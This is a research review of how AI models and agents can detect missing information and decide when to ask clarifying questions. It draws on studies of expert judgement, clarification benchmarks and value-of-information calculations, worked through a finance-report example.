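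Identical X-rays hardly ever occur, so Alur and colleagues look for groups of patients who are alike as far as a whole class of algorithms is concerned. Let *X* be the data, *Y* the outcome and *f* any algorithm in the class. A group is *indistinguishable* if, within it, every algorithm's predictions have almost no relation to the outcome:

|cov(*f*(*X*), *Y*)| ≤ *α* for every *f*, where *α* is small

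Within such a group, the algorithms have already extracted nearly all the information they can. The test then measures the covariance *c* between the expert's predictions and the outcomes. If *c* is clearly above or below zero, the expert has information that the algorithms missed, and a straight line fitted from the expert's predictions to the outcomes will beat every algorithm in the class within that group. When predictions and outcomes are scaled from 0 to 1, the line's squared error is lower by at least 4*c*² − 2*α*. If *c* is zero, the line is flat and the expert's prediction doesn't affect the result.

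Alur and colleagues applied this to three radiologists and eight leading algorithms from a public competition, using 500 X-rays. They took the majority view of five other radiologists as the correct diagnosis. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms were about equally good at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung. But all eight algorithms gave a positive diagnosis for 148 patients, 29.6% of the total. The reported rates imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not. The three radiologists correctly cleared 18, 20 and 8 of those 42.

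This is a weaker case for handing those patients over to a radiologist than it may seem. The same radiologists missed 17, 29 and 7 of the 106 true cases, so they were right about 107, 97 and 107 of the 148 patients. The algorithms were right about 106 because they called every patient positive. The radiologists' verdicts are more useful as evidence than as answers. About 72% of the patients had the condition, but the share was 79% among those the first radiologist called positive and 49% among those the same radiologist cleared. A system that took the verdict as an input could tell these two groups apart, which the algorithms could not do.

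The radiologists in this comparison saw only the X-rays, so they had no private information in the ordinary sense. They must have noticed something in the images that the algorithms missed. The test can't distinguish an expert who has extra facts from one who reads the same data better. This matters because a better algorithm could eliminate an advantage in reading the data, but not one that comes from extra facts.

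Another of their experiments gave people more information than the algorithm had. The task was to predict whether a group of people had escaped from an escape room, a game in which players solve puzzles to leave. People saw a photograph of the group, while the algorithm had only 33 features taken from the photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The algorithm was right 72.2% of the time and the best group of human judges 67.3%. But among photographs that the algorithm scored alike, the human predictions were still somewhat related to the outcome, so people can be worth asking even when they are worse forecasters overall.

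### When the question does not work

The adjustment question depends on people knowing what the algorithm has already used. If they don't, they may count the same evidence twice. A list of features solves this problem for a demand forecast, but only partly for a language model. The model can list the files it opened for a task but not everything it learned in training, so an operator may not know whether the model has already allowed for, say, the usual fall in sales after Christmas.

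The system must also be able to use the answer. An adjustment of +60 is easy to use because it is in the same units as the forecast, but a program that accepts only numbers can't use "the supplier is on strike". Alur and colleagues show that their method also works with free text, such as a doctor's notes, if a model can turn the text into a well-calibrated prediction. Building such a model requires many past notes with known outcomes.

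People can express some knowledge only as a verdict. The editor who can tell that a paragraph has the wrong tone, but not why, can't report a fact or suggest an adjustment. The X-ray results suggest treating such a verdict as evidence and learning from past cases how much weight to give it. That is realistic for a hospital with thousands of patients and a clear record of who was ill. But Alur and colleagues note that their framework assumes a well-defined measure of error and conditions that stay the same over time, and an editor working with an assistant on one article has neither. The assistant may have to accept the editor's verdict on a paragraph and try again.

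### From forecasts to language assistants

Almost all of this evidence concerns numerical predictions, but an assistant's report contains no single number to adjust. The assistant would instead ask something like "What do you know that would change this report?" The operator would answer with a fact, and the assistant would have to work out its consequences.

Giving the assistant a missing fact can prevent errors that people might make when correcting its work by hand. A finance manager who corrects a quarterly report has to find the right months, add them up, recalculate the growth rate and redraw the charts, and could make a mistake at any step. Telling the assistant that the financial year starts in February avoids those mistakes. The advantage should be greatest when one fact affects many parts of a long piece of work. It should disappear for a misspelt name, which the manager can fix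 faster than explain.

The argument is incomplete, however, because a language model can make errors in using a fact, whereas adding the adjustment to the algorithm's figure in the forecasting model introduces no new error. The language model may misunderstand the fact, or apply it to the total and forget to update the charts. If we call these errors *e*₃, telling the assistant the fact is more accurate than correcting the output by hand only when *e*₃ tends to be smaller than *e*₁, the errors the person would make in redoing the work. Better models should reduce *e*₃, while people will presumably keep making mistakes in long calculations at about the same rate.

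Models may not make good use of what people tell them. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) describes a test in which the prompt included a line giving the combined human forecast at the time. Three models based on DeepSeek's R1, which dates from early 2025, showed no measurable improvement. But the added line contained only the forecasters' conclusion, without the facts behind it, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when an operator supplies a fact. Newer models may also do better.

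Researchers in human-computer interaction treat editing an output and steering it through prompts or settings as different kinds of control. The review *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025) lists them separately. But few studies directly compare the two for language assistants, and none of the studies discussed here gives people a private fact and then compares editing the assistant's work with telling it the fact.

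The closest comparison comes from an Indian eye hospital. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch, edited some drafts from OpenAI's GPT-4o directly, and revised others only by instructing the model. Each question received one answer by each method, and two other doctors rated every answer without knowing which method had produced it.

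| | Editing the draft | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the doctors changed | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Average time, all answers | 27.9 seconds | 46.4 seconds |
| Average time, changed answers only | 50.2 seconds | 85.3 seconds |
| Answers rated harmful | 7 | 5 |

Both methods produced better answers than writing from scratch. Instructing the model scored slightly higher than editing. The difference was statistically significant for harmfulness but not for accuracy or completeness, and few answers were harmful under either method. The doctors found instructing the least demanding method even though it took longer. One pointed out that a mistake often came up again in the next sentence, and that the model fixed both places while an editor had to find each one. Nine of the directly edited answers contained grammatical mistakes or other rough phrasing, but none of the model's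 revisions did.

The model also made *e*₃ errors in five cases, where it did not carry out an instruction as the doctor intended, for example by deleting the second sentence when the doctor had asked it to delete the third. Changed answers needed 2.6 instructions on average and as many as seven.

The study does not settle the matter because many of those instructions only described edits, such as "remove the first sentence", and contained no information about eye surgery or the patients. Sharma and colleagues mostly compared two ways of changing a text, rather than comparing changing a text with supplying a missing fact.

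The doctors did have facts that the model lacked. The prompt used to draft the answers did not mention India, so the doctors edited the answers one at a time, changing dollars to rupees and replacing the name of one surgical technique with that of another more common there. One doctor corrected advice to fast for six hours before surgery, because cataract patients usually have a local anaesthetic and need to fast for only two. Sharma and colleagues recommend putting the location and the hospital's practices into the prompt, so that the model has these facts for every answer, but they did not test this.

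Relying on doctors to correct drafts also missed some of what they knew. One draft told patients they could wash their hair after a week. The doctor reviewing it normally says two weeks, but he left the sentence alone because it was "not completely wrong". If the software had asked how long his patients should wait, he could have simply answered "two weeks".

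## Recognising that information is missing

The eye hospital's software could have asked about hair washing only if something had flagged the draft's "a week" as doubtful. An obvious signal to try is the model's confidence in its answer, which researchers have many ways to estimate. Low confidence might suggest that the request left something out, but high confidence doesn't rule this out, because the model may be answering the wrong question. When the finance manager's assistant adds up July, August and September, high confidence in the sum is justified even if those are the wrong months.

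*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 16 measures of uncertainty on 539 questions, each in three versions. The first version has one right answer. The second has several acceptable answers, like a request to name a desert animal. The third leaves out a detail that anyone would need to answer it. For example, "Who directed the 1997 film *Titanic*?" might become "Who directed the film about the ship?" Some measures use the probabilities a model assigns to its words, some check whether repeated answers agree, and one has the model state its confidence.

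Leaving out the detail made the models look more certain on every family of measures used, presumably because they settled on one reading and stuck to it. The desert-animal questions made the models look less certain, because a model might name a camel once and a scorpion the next time, even though both answers are fine. An assistant that asked for clarification whenever its confidence was low would therefore ask about the desert animal but not about the ship.

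*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has an agent give separate scores for its confidence in its next action and its uncertainty about the request, because a single score confuses an unclear goal with a hard task. Separate scores worked better than single scores with several models, although the paper treats prompting for scores as a proof of concept. Other methods check directly for missing information.

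### Comparing the results of different readings

If two readings of a request lead to the same result, the assistant does not need to know which one the operator meant. The ClarifyGPT method applies this idea to code. It has a model write several programs from the same request, runs them, and asks a question when their outputs differ. But the outputs can also differ because one program contains a bug, and the method can miss an ambiguity if the model chooses the same reading every time.

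Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, try to avoid both problems by specifying the possible readings of the request before generating programs. A model proposes questions about the request, each with two plausible answers. The method drops questions that the request already answers or that don't concern what the program should do. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs for each answer, and the method runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts as stable if at least two of the three programs for the same answer produce it. The method keeps the question if the two groups have different stable outputs on at least one input.

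Suppose the finance manager wants a program that totals third-quarter sales, and one candidate question is whether the financial year starts in January or February. Two inputs are enough to show the idea:

| Sales in July, August, September and October | Outputs if the year starts in January | Outputs if it starts in February |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 30, 30, 30 | 30, 30, 20 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 60, 60, 60 | 90, 90, 50 |

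The last program has a bug that leaves out October, but the other two in its group form a majority, so the bug doesn't change the group's stable output. The stable outputs are both 30 for the first input, but 60 and 90 for the second, so the method keeps the question. Another candidate question might be whether to skip a month with no entry or count it as zero. The method drops this question because the choice doesn't affect a total, though it would affect an average. The check can fail if every test input has equal sales in July and October, as the first does, because the method would then drop the question about the financial year as well.

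Fang and colleagues tested the method on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, with a limit of five questions per task. They counted a question as needed if it matched one on the benchmark's list. The results are averages over four models:

| Method | Questions asked that were needed | Needed questions that were asked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to ask or write code | 42% | 19% |
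| ClarifyGPT | 17% | 28% |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% |

CONTRA is clearly the best of these, but it still misses more than 60% of the needed questions. The limit of five questions is only part of the reason, since even all the questions that passed the checks covered only half of those needed. Running the programs also removes some needed questions. Without that step, one model asked 39% of the needed questions instead of 35%, but the share of its questions that were needed fell from 36% to 28%.

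Reports and emails are harder to compare than the outputs of programs. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses a second model to read several answers and judge whether they disagree because the question is unclear or because the first model lacks knowledge. When the researchers clarified questions that the second model had labelled unclear, the first model's uncertainty fell sharply. The method doesn't work when every answer rests on the same wrong guess, because there is then no disagreement to examine.

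### Listing what the task requires

Some tasks come with a list of requirements. A program that books flights needs an origin, a destination and a date, so a missing date is a gap even if a model could guess a likely one. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, builds on the inputs that software tools require and separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's predictions. This should work well for bookings and forms, but it works less well when a filled-in field is ambiguous, as "Q3" is in the sales report.

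For more open-ended work, the agent can write the list. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes agents that turn written briefs into specifications for engineering software that works out where a part needs material. The agents record each detail and tag some as assumed. When allowed to ask questions, the main agent corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete.

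The researchers then allowed questions only about items that the agent had tagged as assumed. The needless questions disappeared, but so did three correct results, because the agent guessed at some of the tagged items instead of asking about them. The researchers suggest, but did not test, using software to stop the agent from continuing until someone has settled every assumed item that would change the design. They warn that compulsory questions could slow the work without improving it.

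### Asking the model what is missing

The cheapest method is to ask the model whether it has enough information. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, tested a demanding version of this on problems that lack exactly one fact. In their simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem asks how many she has now. If *x* is the number she started with, the answer is

*y* = *x* − 1

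and nobody can work out *y* without learning *x*. More generally, a set of unknown facts is *sufficient* if learning all of them would determine the answer. In QuestBench the smallest sufficient set always contains one fact, so a model needs only one question. It chooses from a list of questions that, in examples such as Janet's, includes the option "No questions needed". Because the right choice follows from the problem, marking it requires no judgement about what a user might have wanted.

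The best models chose correctly more than 90% of the time on school maths problems, but the best scores were 50% on logic puzzles and 47% on block-stacking puzzles. A simple search program scored 99.8% on the logic puzzles and 93.9% on the block-stacking puzzles. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may well do better.

QuestBench found that solving a problem and seeing what it lacks are different skills. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking could solve at least one version of every logic puzzle when the missing fact was restored, but it picked the right question to ask for only 37% of the puzzles. One plausible reason is that a solver can apply the rules forwards from the known facts, while finding the gap requires working backwards from the goal to see where each chain of reasoning breaks.

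Real requests often lack several facts. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Harvard's Zitnik Lab and Google DeepMind, extends the QuestBench design to such cases. It defines *k* as the size of the smallest sufficient set of missing facts. Suppose a player in a guessing game knows that an animal can swim and that it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. To be sure of identifying it, the player may need to know whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers, so *k* is 3. A player who first learns that the animal has gills needs no more facts, because it must be the shark.

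The study covers 5,251 problems in maths, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In the main test, a model asks one question per turn and decides when to stop and answer. Huang and colleagues record whether the answer is right and whether the facts the model has gathered are enough to determine the answer, which they call *final sufficiency*. They need both measures because a model can guess correctly without enough facts. On an earlier medical test, a fairly small model got 60% to 70% of cases right from the incomplete opening information alone.

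When the researchers asked how many facts were missing from the logic puzzles, models answered "none" for only 0.6% of problems, though this result is less impressive because the question hints that something is missing. When two facts were missing, models underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. When asked to name the missing facts, no model found the exact set in more than 40% of puzzles with two missing facts, or in more than 20% of those with three. Telling the models how many to look for helped only a little. They solved the same puzzles correctly once they had the missing values, so the difficulty lay in working out what to ask.

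In the full conversations, models often stopped before they had enough information. For 12 of 14 models, logic-puzzle conversations with a poor first question but a useful second one ended with enough information almost as often as those that began well, differing by at most five percentage points. Models that mentioned the particular missing facts in their written reasoning on the first turn were more likely to gather enough information, whereas a general awareness that something was missing made almost no difference. This suggests that a developer should prompt an assistant to name the facts it lacks, not just to say whether it has enough information.

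Researchers can also examine a model's internal states instead of what it writes. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) does this with *probes*, small classifiers that take those states as input. A probe trained on one set of maths problems with missing information worked on others. Given an answerable problem and an unanswerable one, the probes identified the unanswerable one 77% to 97% of the time. But probes trained on single questions could not detect when a conversation had supplied enough information to answer. Probes trained on conversations could, but no better than a classifier that used only which words appeared.

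### Models that can ask but seldom do

A model may notice that information is missing and still not ask for it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) therefore sorts research agents' replies into three groups, according to whether the agent asked a question, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of recognising a gap. Even an agent in the last group might have asked a useful question if something had prompted it to.

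*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 210 questions that lacked the details needed to identify the right answer. Each question had an obscure answer but described only what it had in common with a well-known one. For example, one question describes a team sport in which players take turns to strike a fast projectile while the other side tries to intercept it. The description fits baseball, but the answer is Hornussen, in which players whip a puck down a long field with a rod. An agent could search the web, answer, or ask yes-or-no questions of a simulated user, a program that held the distinguishing details.

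GPT-5, the best of 17 models, got 13.7% right. When given all the details, GPT-5 got 67.9% right and OpenAI's o3 got 71.5%. The agents knew they could ask questions, and they were instructed to identify everything missing and warned that their first understanding was probably incomplete. Raising the limit from 5 to 20 turns only increased GPT-5's average from 1.1 questions to 1.9. But requiring it to ask at least eight questions before answering doubled its accuracy from 20% to 40%.

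So GPT-5 scored low partly because it rarely used an ability it had. That explanation does not fit GPT-4o-mini, which asked a question in 74% of its turns, still got only 7% right, and did worse when forced to ask. A push to ask more often would help GPT-5 but waste the user's time with GPT-4o-mini. Reluctance to ask does not explain all of GPT-5's failures either, since 40% is well short of what it achieved with the full details. Some of the shortfall may come from the format, because a yes or a no conveys much less than a sentence from a real user.

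A later model, GPT-5.5, behaved in much the same way in Fang and colleagues' tests. When they simply prompted it to ask or write code, 59% of its questions were necessary, the highest share in the comparison, but it asked only 15% of the questions it should have. Training a model out of this habit is a separate problem, but a developer can also change the software around the model.

### Giving the check to a separate component

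An agent that is fixing a bug has to notice missing information while it also reads files and writes code. A developer can assign the task of detecting missing information to a separate component. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) uses a classifier to check whether a coding request is clear before any code is written. If the request is unclear, a second model writes a question for the user.

In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), Edwards and Schuster tested a system that checked for missing information throughout the task. The task was to fix bugs in real software projects using reports with important details removed. One agent read and edited the code, while an *intent agent* followed the record of its work to identify what was missing. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this arrangement fixed 69.4% of the bugs, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that both wrote code and decided when to ask. According to Daniel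 Vaughan's *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an agent that could not ask fixed 54.8%, and one with the complete reports fixed 70.4%. The separate check therefore recovered almost all the performance lost by removing the details.

The pair also seems to have recognised when it could manage without help. It asked nothing on 31% of the tasks and fixed 76.9% of those, compared with 77.6% for the agent that could not ask. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the pair also fixed 69.4% of the bugs but averaged 8.7 questions per task, while Claude averaged 3.1 on the tasks where it asked questions.

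Fang and colleagues' results for the same method are much less encouraging. On their programming tasks it asked 24% of the needed questions, compared with 19% for ordinary prompting, and a smaller share of its questions were needed. All questions in that test came before the final program, so the intent agent had little work in progress to inspect. A separate check may help mainly when it can inspect work in progress.

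### Complete requests with a false premise

The methods so far look for missing or ambiguous information, but a request can also be complete, clear and mistaken. Information Matters' *Right Answers to Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a study based on interviews with staff at airport information desks, who regularly get such requests. In one example, someone asks for the nearest Italian restaurant because they want a dish that is in fact Spanish. A search engine will find the restaurant, but the person won't get the dish there.

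Programmers call it the *XY problem* when a person has one goal, assumes that a certain approach will achieve it, and asks only about the approach. *XYBench* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, collects 8,115 such questions. A model wrote more than 6,000 of them from how-to guides, basing them on plausible misconceptions, and most of the rest come from the programming site Stack Overflow. In one example, a baker asks how to thicken frosting that keeps sliding off cupcakes, but it slides because the cupcakes are still warm. Comparing different readings of the question would not help here, because the baker wants thicker frosting in all of them.

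On the Stack Overflow questions, five recent models mentioned a fix for the underlying problem in 59% to 71% of their answers, about as often as the top human answers did (67%). But the models concentrated on the underlying problem in only 35% to 41% of answers, compared with 55% for the humans. A model might spend paragraphs recommending a more powerful vacuum cleaner and then briefly suggest checking the hose for a clog.

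The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because Ai2 used the best human answers to work out what each person really wanted. Ai2 also removed questions where a literal answer would have been good enough, so a model that second-guessed every request could score well on XYBench and be infuriating in ordinary use. But the problem also appears in medicine. Zhu, Chen and colleagues found in *Cancer-Myth* that models' answers to cancer patients were generally accurate but often failed to correct a false assumption in the question.

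When a question rests on a false premise, the assistant and the user usually each have only part of the information they need. The assistant may know that frosting slides off warm cupcakes, but only the baker knows whether these cupcakes had cooled. XYBench gives each model a single reply, so it doesn't test whether the model would ask a clarifying question. In a real conversation, asking "Had they cooled completely?" would be better than giving a recipe for thickening the frosting or a confident diagnosis.

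### Gaps that appear once work has begun

Even a perfect check of the opening request would miss some gaps, because what is missing can depend on what the assistant learns later. In Huang and colleagues' medical problems, for example, whether a patient's pelvic pain is acute or chronic changes which examination should come next. If each question had two possible answers, each leading to a different next question, three rounds would involve 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible questions. Any one patient would need only three of them, but the assistant could not know which three at the start. Models in these tests also gave more accurate final answers when they asked in the right order, even among cases where they eventually gathered every necessary fact.

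Searching can uncover gaps in the same way. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* describes DiscoBench, a test that checks for ambiguity at several points during a search. An agent may find that a description matches more than one person, company or version of a product, which it can seldom know before searching.

Starting work can also fill gaps in an assistant's information. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) gave coding agents incomplete bug reports and compared their questions. Some agents asked immediately, including about details that were already in the code. Claude Sonnet 4 read the code first and asked only about what it could not find there. It learned about as much from the user as an agent based on the Qwen model did, with half as many questions.

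The finance manager's assistant would have to open the company's database to learn that there are two sales tables with different totals, because the phrase "third-quarter sales" doesn't indicate this.

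## Deciding whether to ask and which question to ask

The finance manager's assistant has now found two sales tables with different totals, and it has to settle on one before it can finish the report. It could ask the manager, but it has other options too:

| Option | In the sales report | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the operator | Ask the manager which table is right | Interrupts the manager |
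| Look it up | Check the database's notes or last quarter's report | Takes time and may turn up nothing |
| Proceed on a stated assumption | Use the newer table and say so at the top | Fails if the manager overlooks the note |
| Do work that serves every reading | Give both totals, with labels | Leaves the manager with more to read |
| Decline | Explain why it can't finish the report | Leaves the manager without a report |

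An assistant can combine these, for example by writing the parts of the report that don't depend on the table while it waits for an answer.

Researchers who test agents use similar lists. According to *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), the When2Call benchmark tests whether an agent should use a tool, ask for clarification, answer directly or admit that it cannot answer. Under the labelling rules in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an assistant should not ask as a fallback. If it has enough information, it should answer or act. If no realistic clarification would help, it should say that it cannot answer. For example, asking the manager about the two tables is no use if the manager has never heard of either.

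### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is the expected loss that someone avoids by learning something before acting. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, cite Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) for the idea, along with a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. For a question, it is

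value = expected loss of the best action now − expected loss of the best action after hearing the answer

The assistant doesn't know the answer in advance, so the last term is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is. Asking is worthwhile if the value outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

Suppose the assistant's best guess about the table has a 30% chance of being wrong, a wrong guess wastes 60 minutes, and asking costs 5 minutes. Guessing then loses 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes on average. If the manager always gives the right answer, asking removes this loss, so the answer is worth 18 minutes and costs 5. More generally, if *p* is the chance of a wrong guess, asking is better when

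60*p* > 5, or *p* > 5/60 ≈ 8%

An assistant that is 90% sure it has the right table should therefore ask. If a mistake would waste only 10 minutes, the threshold for asking would be a 50% chance of error, and the assistant should go with its best guess. If the assistant was about to delete one of the tables, and restoring it would take 100 hours, the threshold would be below 0.1%.

Operators make mistakes too. If the manager's answer is right only 90% of the time, asking takes an average of 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 11 minutes, including the time lost to wrong answers. This is still better than the 18 minutes lost by not asking, but the error rate above which the assistant should ask rises to 11/60, or about 18%. If the assistant's own guess is wrong less than 10% of the time, it is more reliable than the manager's answer. The assistant should then use its preferred table whatever the manager says,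 so there is no reason to ask, because a question has value only if some answer would change what the assistant does.

The same arithmetic applies to the other options. Suppose that checking the database's notes takes 2 minutes and answers the question half of the time, and that the assistant asks when it doesn't. This takes 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5 minutes on average, slightly less than the 5 minutes for asking straight away.

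For a stated assumption, suppose that the note takes the manager 1 minute to read and that a prompt correction costs 6 minutes. If the manager always catches a wrong assumption, the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.8 minutes, which is cheaper than asking. But if the manager overlooks half of the wrong assumptions, and each of those wastes the full 60 minutes, the average cost is

1 + 0.3 × (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 60) = 10.9 minutes

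With these numbers, asking becomes the better choice once the manager overlooks more than about one wrong assumption in seven. So stating assumptions suits work that is quick to redo and that somebody will check, but not a report that goes straight to the board.

An answer becomes less valuable as the work proceeds, because it cannot recover effort already spent. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast this value falls for different kinds of information.

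### Choosing between questions

An assistant with several possible questions could calculate the value of each. But this requires an estimate of the loss from every possible mistake, which the assistant often doesn't have. Many researchers use *expected information gain* instead, which measures how much the answer should reduce uncertainty and ignores the losses. They measure uncertainty by its entropy, which for possibilities with probabilities *pᵢ* is

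*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Expected information gain is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after the answer. For instance, eight equally likely specifications have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions that each halve the list will identify the right one.

| Question | Average entropy after the answer | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Splits the eight into four and four | log₂ 4 = 2 bits | 1 bit |
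| Separates one from the other seven | ⅛ × 0 + ⅞ × log₂ 7 = 2.46 bits | 0.54 bits |

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) shows that when all specifications are equally likely, the best question with a given number of answers is always one that divides the specifications evenly among those answers. A question with more answers can reveal more. Asking the operator to choose from all eight specifications would yield the full 3 bits, but the operator would have to read all eight. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore prefer questions that have few possible answers and still divide the possibilities evenly.

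The even split can be nearly useless if some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose seven of the eight specifications are for internal sales reports that differ only in layout, and the eighth is for a tax return that the assistant would file. Choosing the wrong layout does 1 unit of harm. Filing a return that nobody wanted does 100 units, and so does failing to file one that was due.

Without asking, the assistant should choose one of the layouts. Its expected loss is

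⅛ × 100 + 6/8 × 1 = 13.25

A question that splits the list evenly leaves four layouts half of the time, with an expected loss of 0.75, and three layouts and the tax return the other half, with an expected loss of 25.5. The average is 13.125, so the question reduces the expected loss by only 0.125. If the assistant asks "Is this for the tax authority?", a yes reduces the loss to zero and a no leaves seven layouts. The average loss over both answers is 0.75, a reduction of 12.5. That is a hundred times the reduction from the even split, although the question provides about half as much information.

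Expected information gain is a reasonable substitute when all mistakes are about equally serious, or when the assistant can keep asking until only one possible specification is left. Otherwise, it can lead the assistant to waste the operator's patience on questions about minor details such as layout. Some researchers also use it to train models, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026).

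### How language models estimate these quantities

A real request doesn't come with a list of eight specifications and their probabilities, so a language model has to produce the list itself. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, do this with a method based on Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics about choosing the most informative experiment. Before each question, the model proposes possible targets, and the method discards any that contradict earlier answers. The model then suggests several questions and predicts how each remaining target would answer them. The method calculates the expected information gain of each question from these predictions:

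gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer once the target is known

The last term removes questions that would be hard to answer even for someone who knew the target. In the paper's example, the task is to identify a famous person. Whether the person is European and whether they prefer thrash metal to death metal are almost equally uncertain, at 0.97 and 0.89 bits. But knowing the person's identity nearly settles the first question and barely helps with the second, so their information gains are 0.80 and 0.01 bits. Earlier methods left this term out and could have wasted a turn on the music question.

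Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on the game Twenty Questions, in which the player must identify a hidden target. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on each set of 100 targets.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to ask a question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Splitting the possible targets most evenly | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
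| BED-LLM, but the model picks the question by its own judgement | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| BED-LLM, but with the model's unfiltered guesses | 25% | 52% | 19% |

The calculation evidently matters, because the model did much worse when it chose the question it judged most informative from the same candidates. Discarding guesses that contradicted earlier answers usually mattered even more. Models often made such guesses and were too confident in a few favourites, and both problems worsened as the game went on. The method's advantage was smaller when the model had to learn someone's taste in films than when it had to identify an animal.

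Kobalczyk and colleagues found the same weakness. Their method did clearly better when it weighted all possible animals equally than when it weighted them by the model's own probabilities. BED-LLM also gives equal weight to every target that passes its check. So both methods rely on the model to list the possibilities and predict answers, but not to judge how likely each possibility is.

Equal weights suit a game in which researchers choose the targets from a list, but they are less suitable for an office. If the finance manager has used the same table for every report in the past three years, an assistant that treats both tables as equally likely would estimate a 50% chance of guessing wrong when the actual chance may be 2%, and would ask a question it should have skipped.

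Checking guesses is easier in programming. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and colleagues had models write several candidate programs for each of 48 tasks and ask up to four questions about how the program should behave. For example, a model might give an input and ask what the program should return. The method ran every candidate to see which answer it would produce, so it didn't depend on the model's predictions. Choosing the most informative question this way produced more accurate programs than letting the model choose. The gap was smaller for the more capable models, and even those date from 2024, so current models may gain less.

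Suri and colleagues apply a simpler calculation to software tools, whose inputs often come from a known list. Suppose a user says "call Alex from work" and has two contacts called Alex. If only one of them has a work number, the assistant can rule out the other without asking. When several values remain, the method gives each the same probability. It then scores a question by how much the answer should raise the probability of the best tool call:

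score = expected probability of the best call after the answer − probability of the best call now − penalty for repetition

The penalty grows each time the assistant asks about the same detail again. The assistant stops asking when the best score is too low relative to its confidence in the best call.

Suri and colleagues tested this on ambiguous requests in areas such as travel booking and stock trading. With GPT-4o, the method got 59.7% of tool calls completely right and asked an average of 1.39 questions, while the next-best method got 55.7% right and asked 2.56. The reduction in questions is more impressive than the gain in accuracy, which is small given how much the results varied between tasks. The method also asked an average of 1.08 unnecessary questions when the request was already complete.

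Suri and colleagues' score counts every wrong call as equally bad. In the tax example, a question that splits the list evenly and a question about the tax authority would each raise the chance of choosing the right specification from one in eight to one in four. Both questions would get the same score, although one is a hundred times more useful.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid this problem with REVOIR, a method that estimates the value of information itself. A model generates several things the user might want and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to each candidate question, finds the best action after each answer, and estimates how good the result would be. REVOIR asks a question only if the expected result, minus the effort of reading and answering, is better than the result of acting at once. *Value of Information* (2026) uses a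 similar rule and stops asking when no question is worth the effort.

On a set of ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR answered about as accurately as a version that maximised information gain. But with GPT-5.4-mini, that version and another that kept asking until its uncertainty was low enough needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

The benefit was larger in a simulated kitchen, where an assistant had to prepare meals for users with unstated preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model trained to ask about preferences satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR did about as well as always asking, with one-eleventh as many questions. Asking carried almost no penalty in this test, so REVOIR presumably skipped most of those questions because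 it predicted that the answers wouldn't change the meal.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let simulated users correct the assistant's answer afterwards, so the assistant could get information by answering as well as by asking. With a small Llama model, REVOIR then asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections fell, while it rose for all the other methods. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned for longer without REVOIR, it did not show the same judgement, as it asked for very few clarifications and apparently spent the extra effort on composing its answer.

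REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue questions that are useful only in combination. An assistant that needs both a supplier's name and a part number to place an order gains little from either answer alone, so it might ask for neither. REVOIR's estimates also depend on how well a model predicts what the user wants and how they would answer. It did fairly well when these predictions were inaccurate, but the test users were language models.

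### Searching instead of asking

Searching doesn't interrupt the operator, so an assistant might reasonably keep searching for as long as it can. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) used DiscoBench to test whether this works. DiscoBench is a set of 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that each take several searches to answer. The questions contain 463 ambiguities, where the description fits several candidates, leaves out how to rank the results, or contains a factual error. An agent can search, answer, or ask a simulated user, who has a clue that resolves the ambiguity.

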